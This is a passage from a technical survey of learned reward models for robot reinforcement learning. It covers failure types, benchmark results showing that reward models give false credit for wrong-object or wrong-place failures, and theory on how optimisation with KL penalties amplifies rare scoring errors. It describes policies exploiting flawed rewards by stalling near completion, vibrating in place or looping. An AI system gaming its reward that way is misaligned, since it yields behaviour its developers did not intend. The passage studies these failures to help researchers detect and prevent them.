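| Drop or failed release | 704 | 41.4% |
| Loss of a condition already achieved | 66 | 3.9% |
| Placement at a wrong destination | 54 | 3.2% |
| Completed action without its effect | 15 | 0.9% |

The rarer rows include some odd executions. In one, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over, which reduced the completion score to zero. The benchmark's examples of actions that don't have their intended effect include wiping a table with an empty gripper and pressing a switch that does not flip.

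The shares don't show how often each kind of failure happens. One event can account for several falls, and the 66 losses of an achieved condition came from only seven executions. The scoring rules also grant provisional credit during an attempt and withdraw it if the attempt fails, so a fall in the top row need not be a physical setback. A robot that works on the wrong object throughout may never earn credit that it could lose. The shares also depend on how executions were selected, because the annotators worked mainly from a pool of 1,500 that Liang and colleagues had spread across zero, partial and full scores.

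Stalls are missing from the table because a robot that stops making progress leaves the score flat. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues include them in the three classes they use to test whether Robometer detects failures. Irreversible failures are drops and spills, insufficient-progress failures are executions that stall or end too early, and non-terminal failures include hovering, oscillation and partial completion. The last two classes overlap, since one of the paper's illustrations of insufficient progress shows an arm that oscillates without finishing. The 70 failures in the test are split evenly between irreversible and insufficient-progress failures, so the test doesn't measure how common each class is.

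Trouble with grasping is common in other studies too. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) sorted a policy's failures on household tasks into ten categories, and failure to grasp was the most frequent. In most of those cases, the robot could not grip the object where it lay and would have had to move it first. Confused objects and wrong placements were separate, less frequent categories.

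*ROBOGATE* (2026) reports failures by type for a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper: 38.1% ran out of time, 26.6% lost their grip, 20.4% ended in a collision and 14.9% missed the grasp. Its sampling concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, so these are not everyday rates. Three other arms used a suction gripper that locked onto an object at contact, and all their failures were missed grasps. A reward model trained on failures from the suction grippers would therefore have no examples of an object slipping out of a gripper.

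These studies suggest that failed grasps, drops and stalls make up most failures before any training on a learned reward. Picking up the wrong object, putting it in the wrong place and undoing something already achieved seem to be rarer, though this depends heavily on the scene. A robot facing a single object cannot pick up the wrong one, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues list doing so among the main errors of $\pi_0$ on its cluttered table. The proportions may also change once training starts to favour whichever failures score well.

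### Why early exploration makes false positives so costly

When nearly every execution fails, even a very accurate success detector produces more false successes than real ones. Let $p$ be the share of executions that succeed and $f$ the share of failures that the detector wrongly passes. If the detector catches every success, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

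Take a detector with $f=1\%$ and give it 100,000 executions from policies of different quality.

| Executions that succeed | Real successes | False positives | Positive verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 800 | 96% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, and only the policy differs. Most of the executions it rewards are failures until the policy's success rate reaches about 1%, the detector's false-positive rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, a training run of 5,040 executions, the size of the drawer experiment, would contain about five real successes and 50 failures that the detector rewards.

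Developers can easily miss this if they measure a detector on a balanced test set. With as many successes as failures, 99% of the positive verdicts are correct, but that figure doesn't apply to the start of training. The false-positive rate carries over better, though it also depends on which failures the test contained. Random exploration produces failures that demonstrations and synthetic negatives cover poorly. If the false-positive rate on those failures is 5% instead of 1%, only 2% of the positive verdicts in the top row are correct. Consistent errors are the easiest for a policy to repeat, but even unrelated false positives dilute the influence of the few real successes on the policy.

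Starting from a pretrained policy helps considerably, since $\pi_0$'s initial 20% success rate on the bowl task corresponds to the third row. But it doesn't help if the detector errs often enough. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained on that task with RoboReward as the detector, 45 of its 51 positive verdicts were false, mostly because it gave top grades when the robot had handled something other than the bowl. Each positive verdict also ended the attempt, so after a false one the robot could not go on to complete the task. In the same set-up, all 18 of Robometer's positive verdicts were correct.

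## How reward models score real robot failures

RoboReward's 45 false verdicts came from one task and one starting policy. Several groups have measured scoring errors more broadly by running reward models on recorded attempts by real robots, without training a policy on the scores. People checked how well each attempt had gone.

### Agreement with human rankings

Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human judgements from RoboArena, the collection of policy attempts that RoboReward also trained on. In each RoboArena trial, an evaluator chooses an instruction, and several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy is which.

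The reward models were ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM, and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM whose developers had trained it to estimate progress. For each execution $i$, Tian and colleagues added up the predicted reward over all steps,

$$\hat y^i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r^i_t.$$

They then took every pair of attempts at the same task that the evaluator had given different scores. Agreement is the share of these pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the evaluator, so random guessing gives 0.5.

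The three models' agreement scores were 0.72 to 0.77 for picking and placing objects, so even the best model misordered almost one pair in four. Agreement fell to the low or mid 0.6s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. It was 0.52 to 0.62 for tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

Individual videos show the kind of mistake that can produce these numbers. In one RoboArena execution, the robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some beside it. GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores during the spill. In a video that Tian and colleagues recorded themselves, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

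Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward bad behaviour. The videos support this, but the agreement figures don't show the direction of the error, because a model can misorder a pair by overrating the worse attempt or by underrating the better one. A pair with human scores of 40 and 45 also counts as much as a pair with 0 and 100, so some of the disagreement on tool use may be over nearly equal attempts.

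Summing rewards over each execution causes a further problem when executions differ in length. A robot that stalls at a progress score of 0.5 for 200 steps collects 100, while one that finishes in 60 steps with an average score of 0.5 collects 30. The stalled robot could therefore rank first even if the reward model scores every frame sensibly.

### Errors on a five-point scale

RoboRewardBench, the test set that Lee and colleagues built alongside RoboReward, avoids the problem of length because each model gives one grade to the whole execution. It has 2,831 examples with correct grades $r_i$ from 1 to 5. The measure is the mean absolute error,

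$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the predicted grade. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models. The overall figures below average the errors over the benchmark's data sources, of which RoboArena is the largest, with 1,000 examples.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
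| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Most of these models do worse on RoboArena, where the failures are real, than on the benchmark as a whole, where most failures are synthetic. Gemini 3 Pro's error is almost 0.4 of a grade higher on RoboArena. This is only weak evidence that real failures are harder to score, because RoboArena also differs from the other sources in its scenes and tasks, and a few models do better on it.

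An average error also hides the mistakes that matter most for training. A model that is one grade off on two out of three executions has an average error of 0.67. A model that gives a 5 to one complete failure in every six executions and grades the rest perfectly has the same average error. Training on the second model's grades would directly reinforce failures, while a developer might be able to tolerate the first model's errors.

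RoboReward also had an advantage because it was trained on the same collections, although with different task descriptions. A person checked every test label, and Lee and colleagues discarded the examples that failed. That makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removed some borderline executions, which would be hard for a reward model to score too.

The errors vary widely between robots. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one source and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo. A model that does well overall may therefore still have a large error on a particular robot.

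### Order correlation and the clock

For progress scores, researchers often report order correlation, also called value-order correlation or VOC. They take a successful execution and correlate the predicted scores with the frame numbers:

$$\text{VOC}=\operatorname{corr}\big((\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_T),\,(1,\dots,T)\big).$$

A value near 1 means the score rises steadily from start to finish. The measure is popular because it needs no labels beyond the order of the frames. But a score that tracks only elapsed time also gets a high value.

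Liang and colleagues demonstrated the flaw with a control that works like the clock rule in the drawer example. The control had an order correlation of 1.000, while the best reward model, the general-purpose VLM Claude Opus 5.5, had 0.929. Yet the control gives every execution the same final score, whether or not the robot succeeded, and its score can never fall.

Order correlation is still useful as a minimum requirement, because a progress score that doesn't rise during a clean success is flawed. But a high order correlation isn't reliable evidence that a model will detect failures. Among 18 specialised reward models, it was only weakly related to how well a model detected setbacks, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among seven general-purpose VLMs, the relation was stronger, at 0.71.

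Elapsed time also affects the scores of imperfect executions. Liang and colleagues took 131 executions in which the robot undid some of its progress or left the task incomplete, and correlated each model's scores with both elapsed time and the true state of the task. For 17 of 27 models, the correlation with time was higher on most of these executions. For Robometer, it was higher on 75% of them. However, the typical difference between the two correlations was small, at no more than 0.05, so the scores do not simply reflect elapsed time.

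### Detecting setbacks

The completion scores in RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark of real-robot videos, can be used to show whether a reward model's score falls when the robot loses progress on its task. Whenever the completion score changed, Liang and colleagues checked whether the model predicted a change in the same direction.

Two numbers describe how well a model detects falls. Recall is the share of real falls that it detects, and precision is the share of its predicted falls that are real. The F1 score combines them:

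$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The table converts the published precision and recall into detections and false alarms per 100 real falls. A false alarm is a fall predicted while the task was advancing. All the models in the table took input from a single camera.

| Model | Falls detected per 100 | False alarms | F1 |
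|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 24 | 9 | 0.366 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time | 36 | 73 | 0.340 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27 | 70 | 0.272 |
| Robometer | 26 | 119 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 4 | 17 | 0.072 |
| Predicting a fall every time | 100 | 921 | 0.178 |

OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol had the best single-camera result, 0.366, but still missed three in four falls. VLAC-Cut, whose training executions included failures and recoveries, did best among the specialised models. The last row is calculated from the share of changes that were falls, 9.8%. Five of the 18 specialised models with single-camera progress scores did not beat even the very low score in that row.

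RoboReward has the lowest score partly because its developers built it to grade whole executions. Liang and colleagues obtained a progress curve by having it grade longer and longer portions of each video. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, so its output stayed the same on 73% of them, which the test counts as misses. Robometer receives only eight frames from a video that typically lasts about 15 seconds, so a brief setback can fall between two frames.

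The F1 score also ignores the size of a change. A dip of 0.01 in a model's score while the robot advances counts as a false alarm, although it would hardly affect a policy's reward. A missed drop in progress is more serious when the reward is the change in progress, because the robot keeps the reward for progress it has undone.

### Four kinds of misleading execution

Most falls in the benchmark follow a failed attempt or a drop, which are fairly easy to see. Liang and colleagues therefore put together four sets of videos, called contrast suites, in which a cue that normally accompanies success occurs without it:

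- In Action–Effect, the robot makes the right motion without the required result. For example, it makes a watering motion without watering the plant.
- In Semantic/Ordered Constraint, the robot handles an object competently but chooses the wrong object or destination, leaves something out, or skips a required step.
- In Persistence/Reversal, the robot achieves something and then undoes it.
- In Visibility, the camera hides some or all of what a person would need to judge the task.

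Each misleading execution is paired with one that deserves a higher score, except in the Visibility suite, where it is usually paired with a clearer view of the same execution. The correct answer is an ordering, a drop in the score or a refusal to judge, never a particular number, so the same test works for models that use different scales.

Reward models performed worst when the robot used the wrong object or destination. On the Constraint suite, 19 of 26 models scored below a control that always predicts progress, as measured by Macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls). In one execution, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score to full completion. Of the nine models whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted for this video, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero.

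For each cause of a fall, Liang and colleagues compared how often a model detected the fall with how often it predicted one at any moment, since a model that predicts falls constantly will catch some by luck. The general-purpose VLMs detected falls after a drop or failed release 10 to 36 percentage points more often than this base rate, but never exceeded it by more than 4 points after a placement at the wrong destination. Robometer detected falls after wrong placements 19 points more often than its base rate, but no specialised model detected more than half of these falls.

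Models reacted more strongly when the robot undid its own work. Robometer detected 55% of the falls that followed the loss of an achieved condition, while RoboReward detected none. VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, despite its good overall result. These figures come from only seven executions, so a few unusual videos could change them considerably. In one of the seven, the robot knocks over the bookshelf. Five of nine models cut their scores to 0.05 or below when it fell, but VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1, another specialised model, finished with higher scores than before.

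### Where the scores are useful

The same models do much better when they only have to rank finished executions. In each of 28 tasks whose executions differed in final completion, Liang and colleagues selected the execution that each model gave the highest final score. This was the most complete execution in 85% of the tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model that grades whole executions. TOPReward's 38% was slightly below the 44% expected from a random choice.

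Filtering executions by their final scores worked even better. Liang and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of all executions. Full successes made up 100% of the executions selected with Robometer and 93% of those selected with RoboReward, compared with 47% for a random selection. RoboReward did this well despite detecting setbacks poorly, so grading a finished attempt is evidently a different skill from detecting a setback.

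These results depend on how common success is. When 47% of executions succeed, a model can fill the top tenth of its ranking with only the clearest successes. If only 1% succeed, as may happen early in training, at least 90% of the top tenth must be failures, however good the ranking is.

False credit measures the risk to a policy more directly. Liang and colleagues counted how many of 34 failed executions from the Action–Effect and Constraint suites received a final score at least as high as that of the median successful execution of the same task.

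| Model | Failures scored like a typical success |
|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| TOPReward | 56% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and a developer rewards every execution that reaches the median score of successful executions. By definition, half of the successes earn the reward. With Robometer's rate of false credit, about 58% of the rewarded executions would be real successes, compared with about 18% with TOPReward's.

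Robometer's 9% is three executions out of 34, with a standard 95% confidence interval of 2% to 24%. The failures in these suites were chosen because they look like successes, but the benchmark does not show that ordinary failures earn false credit less often. In a separate check on 33 executions that ended with nothing completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave false credit to 15%, Robometer to 21% and TOPReward to 58%. Both samples are too small to show which kind of failure earns false credit more often, but even the strongest models sometimes score a complete failure as a success.

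### Three explanations

Tian and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the lack of failures in the training data. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *VLAW*. They trained a policy partly on videos generated by a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will record after each action. Without further training, Qwen3-VL was not accurate enough at detecting success in these videos, so they trained it on labelled outcomes from real executions, 50 for each of five kinds of task, and added a confidence threshold to reduce false positives.

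The world model shows more clearly what a lack of failures in the training data can do. Guo and colleagues trained it further on expert executions, then replayed 50 recorded interactions. The robot had failed in 20 of these, but the world model's video showed a success in 11 of those 20. After training that also included the policy's own executions, many of them failures, the video showed a false success in one. A world model predicts videos and does not score them, so the result doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The extra executions also provided more training data on the tested tasks, so the failures may not account for the whole improvement.

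Other results are hard to explain by a lack of failures in the training data alone. VLAC-Cut was trained on failures and recoveries, yet it scored half of the misleading failures as high as a typical success. RoboReward was trained on real failures and still detected few setbacks. Larger networks also made little difference, changing Macro-F1 by between −0.007 and +0.027 within a model series.

Another explanation is weak grounding, meaning that the model does not reliably connect the words of the instruction to the objects and places in the images. This fits the contrast between drops and wrong destinations, because a drop looks like a failure whatever the instruction was, while a product in the wrong basket looks fine unless one checks which basket the instruction named.

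Liang and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the instruction. They took moments at which a full task was unfinished but a narrower part of it was complete. For example, if the robot has to put two books on a shelf and has shelved one, the instruction to shelve that one book is complete. The narrower instruction should therefore get the higher score. When shown the whole video, the general-purpose VLMs scored the narrower instruction higher in 68% to 90% of 322 such comparisons. Robo-Dopamine's four versions did so in only 29% to 38%, and SOLE-R1 in 45%. Each comparison used the same images for both instructions, so neither strange behaviour nor a hidden object can explain the difference.

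RoboRMBench, a benchmark of 2,390 executions included in Liang and colleagues' survey, tests whether rewards stay the same when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Jeung and colleagues, who built it, report contradictory rewards for the same execution. A model can therefore overreact to wording as well as underreact to changes in meaning.

Weak language grounding and a lack of failures in the training data overlap as explanations, because adding the right kind of failure would also improve grounding. Examples in which the robot handles the wrong object would penalise a model for ignoring the object's name in the instruction, while more examples of dropped cups would not.

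A third possible explanation is that reward models fail mainly because they lack signals such as force, touch and sound, in which case more failure data would not help. Tian and colleagues accept that this is a real limitation, but reply that people judged the same behaviour accurately without those signals.

The reply counters the claim that touch or sound is necessary, but it doesn't show that the camera images given to a model always contain enough information, because a person watching a robot on site can look from a better angle. Liang and colleagues therefore labelled whether each view was sufficient for judging the task, and over a third were not fully sufficient. When they compared models on the same executions from sufficient and reduced views, the reduced views lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 models, by at most 0.129.

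A camera view that misses part of the task can make scores too low as well as too high. One robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which did not show the opener going in. In 22 other videos, the view did not show how the task was going. When six of the seven general-purpose VLMs had to choose between progress and a setback from two frames, they chose progress for 55% to 99% of the changes. Neither these VLMs nor the other models had a way to indicate that the evidence was missing.

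Additional cameras helped some models considerably. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two moments at a time on 205 clips recorded by three cameras, its F1 score for falls rose from 0.348 with the main view to 0.514 with all three. Its Macro-F1 improved by almost as much on the clips where any one view was enough for a person to judge. A view that is enough for a person may still be too little for a model, so Tian and colleagues probably underestimate how much models could gain from better views.

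The camera cannot explain all of the errors, though. Even on sufficient views, the best single-camera model in that comparison had a Macro-F1 of 0.618. Weak grounding better explains errors about the wrong object or place. A lack of failure examples in training probably contributes to those errors and to missed drops and spills, but none of the benchmark comparisons varied the number of training failures while keeping everything else the same.

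### Real failures and distance from the training data

These tests all contain real failures, but they seldom measure how far a video is from the model's training data. Lee and colleagues used separate task descriptions for training and testing, which makes the test tasks new but does not measure how unfamiliar the behaviour is. RBM-EVAL, Robometer's own test set, contains 571 videos labelled out of distribution, but a yes-or-no label does not show how far they are from the training data. Outsiders cannot check which robot videos general-purpose VLMs were trained on.

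A more informative test would measure how far each video is from its nearest neighbours in the training set and check, separately for successes and failures, whether errors grow with that distance. If the model scores failures less accurately than successes even when they closely resemble training examples, it has trouble judging failure itself, and unfamiliarity is not the main cause.

RoboReward's results suggest that unfamiliarity is only part of the problem. It trained on graded RoboArena attempts, including natural failures by the same type of robot, but its error on new RoboArena tasks was 0.768 of a grade, higher than its average across the benchmark.

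## How optimisation turns scoring errors into behaviour

Average errors such as RoboReward's 0.768 of a grade are measured on fixed recordings, but training changes what the robot does. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows when a low average error guarantees a good policy.

### Low error, high regret

Fluri and colleagues consider rewards for single steps. Let $D$ be the distribution of situations $s$ and actions $a$ in the reward model's data, $R$ the true reward and $\hat R$ the learned one. The reward model's average error is at most $\epsilon$ if

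$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right]\le\epsilon,$$

where $\text{range}\,R$ is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. They measure the policy by its regret,

$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J_R(\pi)-J_R(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J_R(\pi)-\min_\pi J_R(\pi)}.$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given $\epsilon$ and regret limit $L$, a data distribution is safe if maximising any reward model with an error of at most $\epsilon$ always gives a regret below $L$.

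If the data cover every combination of situation and action, however thinly, a small enough error makes them safe. As the average error approaches zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, until a policy that is best for one is also best for the other. Fluri and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J_R}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{(s,a)}D(s,a)\cdot L.$$

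The bound is hard to meet because it depends on $\min D$, the probability of the rarest combination in the data. Discounted totals cannot differ by more than $\text{range}\,R/(1-\gamma)$, so the right-hand side is never more than $L\cdot\min D/\sqrt2$. If the rarest combination makes up one example in 10,000 and the developer wants a regret below 0.1, the average error must be below about seven in a million. Camera images and arm movements can combine in so many ways that the rarest combination will be far less common than one in 10,000. A better proof would not help much, because the bound is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

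Developers therefore have to accept some fixed error, and at any fixed error some data distributions are unsafe. Fluri and colleagues consider a policy with a regret of at least $L$, where the states it visits and the actions it takes there make up less than $\epsilon$ of the data. They show that some reward model looks acceptable on the data but makes this bad policy optimal.

Such a model can copy the true reward everywhere except where the bad policy goes, and assign the highest possible reward there. This changes less than $\epsilon$ of the data, and no reward changes by more than the full range, so the average error stays below $\epsilon$. But the bad policy collects the highest reward at every step, so no other policy can do better under this model.

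Suppose that the robot opens the wrong drawer in 0.5% of the executions in a test set for the drawer task. A reward model gives each of these executions a 1 instead of a 0 and scores the rest correctly. Its average error on the test set is 0.005, but it would give a perfect score to a policy that opens the wrong drawer every time.

Adding examples of the wrong drawer would expose this error, but a robot can fail in many ways, and each new example takes up part of a limited dataset. If at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies have no situation-action pair in common, every possible dataset is unsafe, because the policies' shares of the data add up to at most 1 and so at least one policy has a share of $\epsilon$ or less. With an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

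These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if one bad reward model fits it, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. The theorem shows that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy, but it does not predict a bad one. For robots, though, the bad reward model is fairly realistic, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave full marks when a product was in the wrong basket.

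### What a KL penalty does to each execution

Developers often try to limit the damage with a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of execution $\tau$ under the starting policy, $\pi(\tau)$ its probability under the trained one, and $r(\tau)$ its reward. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau)-\beta\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

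The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. It is zero if they behave identically and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started, which makes the optimisation weaker.

The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, set out for language models:

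$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

Each execution's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The proof takes two lines. The logarithm of the formula gives $\log\pi_0(\tau)+r(\tau)/\beta=\log\pi_\beta(\tau)+\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

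$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so $\pi_\beta$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of states, which is the version a robot needs. As *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out, the last term is also exactly how far a policy falls short of the optimum.

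Luo and colleagues apply the formula to robot executions. It is an idealisation in which training can set the probability of each execution separately. A real network cannot raise the probability of one grasp without affecting similar grasps, and it cannot control how a dropped cup rolls. The formula also only reweights executions that the starting policy could already produce, whereas training can create new behaviour. It is still useful for predicting which outcomes will become more common, and it agreed fairly well with the changes that Luo and colleagues measured.

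### Weak and strong optimisation

A hypothetical starting policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts. Another 10% are look-alike failures, such as opening the wrong drawer, and the other 80% are plain failures in which little happens. The reward model scores successes 0.9, look-alike failures 0.8 and plain failures 0.1, so it ranks them correctly.

At $\beta=0.5$ the three multipliers are $e^{1.8}\approx6.05$, $e^{1.6}\approx4.95$ and $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 0.605, 0.495 and 0.977, which add up to 2.077. Dividing by this total makes successes 29% of executions, look-alikes 24% and plain failures 47%. The share of successes has almost tripled, but the share of look-alike failures has also more than doubled.

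The table adds stronger optimisation and a second reward model, which gives the look-alike 0.95 and so ranks it slightly above a success.

| | Success | Look-alike | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Look-alike scored 0.8, $\beta=0.5$ | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Look-alike scored 0.8, $\beta=0.1$ | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Look-alike scored 0.8, $\beta=0.02$ | 99% | 1% | 0% |
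| Look-alike scored 0.95, $\beta=0.5$ | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Look-alike scored 0.95, $\beta=0.1$ | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Look-alike scored 0.95, $\beta=0.02$ | 8% | 92% | 0% |

At $\beta=0.5$ the two reward models have nearly the same effect, even though one ranks successes above look-alikes and the other doesn't. Under weak optimisation, the new share of an outcome $c$ is approximately

$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

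where $p_0(c)$ is its starting share, $\bar r_c$ its mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean reward over all executions. An outcome therefore grows if its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. Most executions in the example are plain failures, so the overall mean is only 0.25, and a look-alike exceeds it easily with either score.

Luo and colleagues add that an outcome should be compared with the executions it can replace. If the policy can exchange any outcome for any other, as on the drawer task, the comparison includes all executions. If the policy has fewer options, the mean that an outcome must exceed may be different.

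The same rule holds at every optimisation strength if one uses the policy's mean reward at that strength, which rises as plain failures disappear. With the correctly ranked rewards, the share of look-alikes grows until the mean reaches 0.8, near $\beta=0.2$. By then they make up about 35% of executions, and only stronger optimisation reduces them. With the wrongly ranked rewards, the share of successes peaks at about 41% near $\beta=0.18$, when the mean reaches 0.9, and then falls below its starting level.

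A developer who watches only the success rate would see steady improvement in the early part of both runs. Which way success eventually goes depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_\beta(\text{success})}{p_\beta(\text{look-alike})}=\frac{p_0(\text{success})}{p_0(\text{look-alike})}\;e^{(r_{\text{success}}-r_{\text{look-alike}})/\beta}.$$

A score advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.2 at $\beta=0.5$ and by 148 at $\beta=0.02$. Small differences among the highest scores therefore determine the outcome of strong optimisation, even though they barely affect a benchmark average.

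### Rare errors at the top of the scale

Scores also vary within each kind of outcome. Suppose the model gives the same correctly ranked rewards as before, except that one plain failure in a hundred gets a perfect 1.0. These false positives make up 0.8% of all executions before training, and they raise the mean reward of plain failures only from 0.100 to 0.109. After training, they make up 3% of executions at $\beta=0.5$, 14% at $\beta=0.1$ and 92% at $\beta=0.02$.

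The behaviour that strong optimisation produces depends on which executions score highest, even if they were rare at first. This makes poor coverage a problem here too, because a learned reward can have large errors on executions that are rare in the data, with little effect on its average error.

A KL penalty gives some protection if the reward has a fixed range. With rewards between 0 and 1, no execution's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$ that factor is 7.4, so a failure that starts at one in a million stays below one in 100,000. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so the same failure could reach 2%.

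Fluri and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about KL penalties. They show that a reward model trained on comparisons between outputs of the starting policy can fit those comparisons well and still lead to high regret after penalised training, if in every situation there is some bad action that the policy very rarely takes. The comparisons seldom include that action, so misjudging it adds little to the reward model's training error. However, their argument allows the mistaken reward to be large enough to outweigh any penalty. The result is less worrying for a detector that scores each execution once, because a success probability cannot exceed 1. It is more worrying for rewards that add up over many steps, since 240 rewards of up to 1 can total 240.

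More encouragingly, they also show that the penalised policy is sure to do better than the one it started from if the data cover everything, the average error is low enough, and there was room for improvement under the penalty. But the required error can again be impractically small.

### Three ways to pay for progress

A developer can turn a progress score into a reward in several ways, and some of them encourage the wrong behaviour even if every score is correct.

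The simplest way to use a progress score as a reward is to give the robot the score at every step. This favours stalling, just as adding up the scores of a recording does. If the execution ends when the drawer is open, a robot at a progress score of 0.9 with 190 steps left receives 171 by holding the drawer almost open, but only about 9.5 by finishing within ten steps. This incentive disappears if the execution continues after success, because the robot then receives 1 per step for an open drawer and 0.9 for an almost open one.

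*Dejavu* (2025) describes the same problem in a method that rewards a robot for resembling a stored execution it has retrieved. A policy can find a pose that looks similar and vibrate in place. The method therefore adds terms that reward progress and motion and discourage idling. Without the terms against idling, the policy succeeded about as often on LIBERO but took noticeably longer.

Paying the change in progress removes most of the gain from waiting, because standing still earns nothing. With discounting, however, the intermediate scores no longer cancel, and the payments add up to

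$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(p_{t+1}-p_t)=-p_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}p_t,$$

which is a smaller version of paying for progress at every step. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) argues from this equation that the policy will prefer a safe, nearly finished state to a risky attempt to finish.

Even without discounting, partial credit makes the robot too cautious wherever the last step is risky. Suppose the robot's score is 0.9, and a final push will either complete the task, raising the score to 1, or ruin it for good, dropping the score to 0. The push gains 0.1 if it works and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, so it is worth trying only if it works more than 90% of the time. With a reward of 1 for completion and 0 for anything else, the push would be worth trying at any chance of success.

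A reward for progress also has to penalise lost progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

A reward model that misses setbacks can recreate this loop, depending on its output. If it scores each moment and the developer uses the difference between consecutive scores as the reward, the rewards around any loop cancel, because they add up to the final score minus the initial one. But some models predict the change directly, such as VLAC, which Zhang and colleagues describe as comparing an image from before an action with one from after it. These predictions don't have to cancel around a loop. If the model always gives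 0.5 for opening the drawer but subtracts 0.5 for only one closing in three, each cycle of opening and closing adds about 0.33 on average.

*Robo-Dopamine* also predicts changes, but converts them into a progress score between 0 and 1 before computing the reward. A repeated error can then push the score toward 1 but not beyond it. To reduce this drift, the method averages the accumulated score with two others, which compare the current images directly with the start and the goal, respectively. In tests on three real tasks, using the accumulated score alone lowered the average success rate from 85.0% to 70.0%.

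The third reward scheme ends the execution when a success detector fires. Luo and colleagues explain that Robometer's published training recipe combines this with a penalty for every step and a reward for progress. If the penalty is larger than the progress reward, each further step lowers the total, so the policy does better by finishing quickly. This discourages lingering, but it makes a false detection more valuable because the robot also avoids the remaining penalties.

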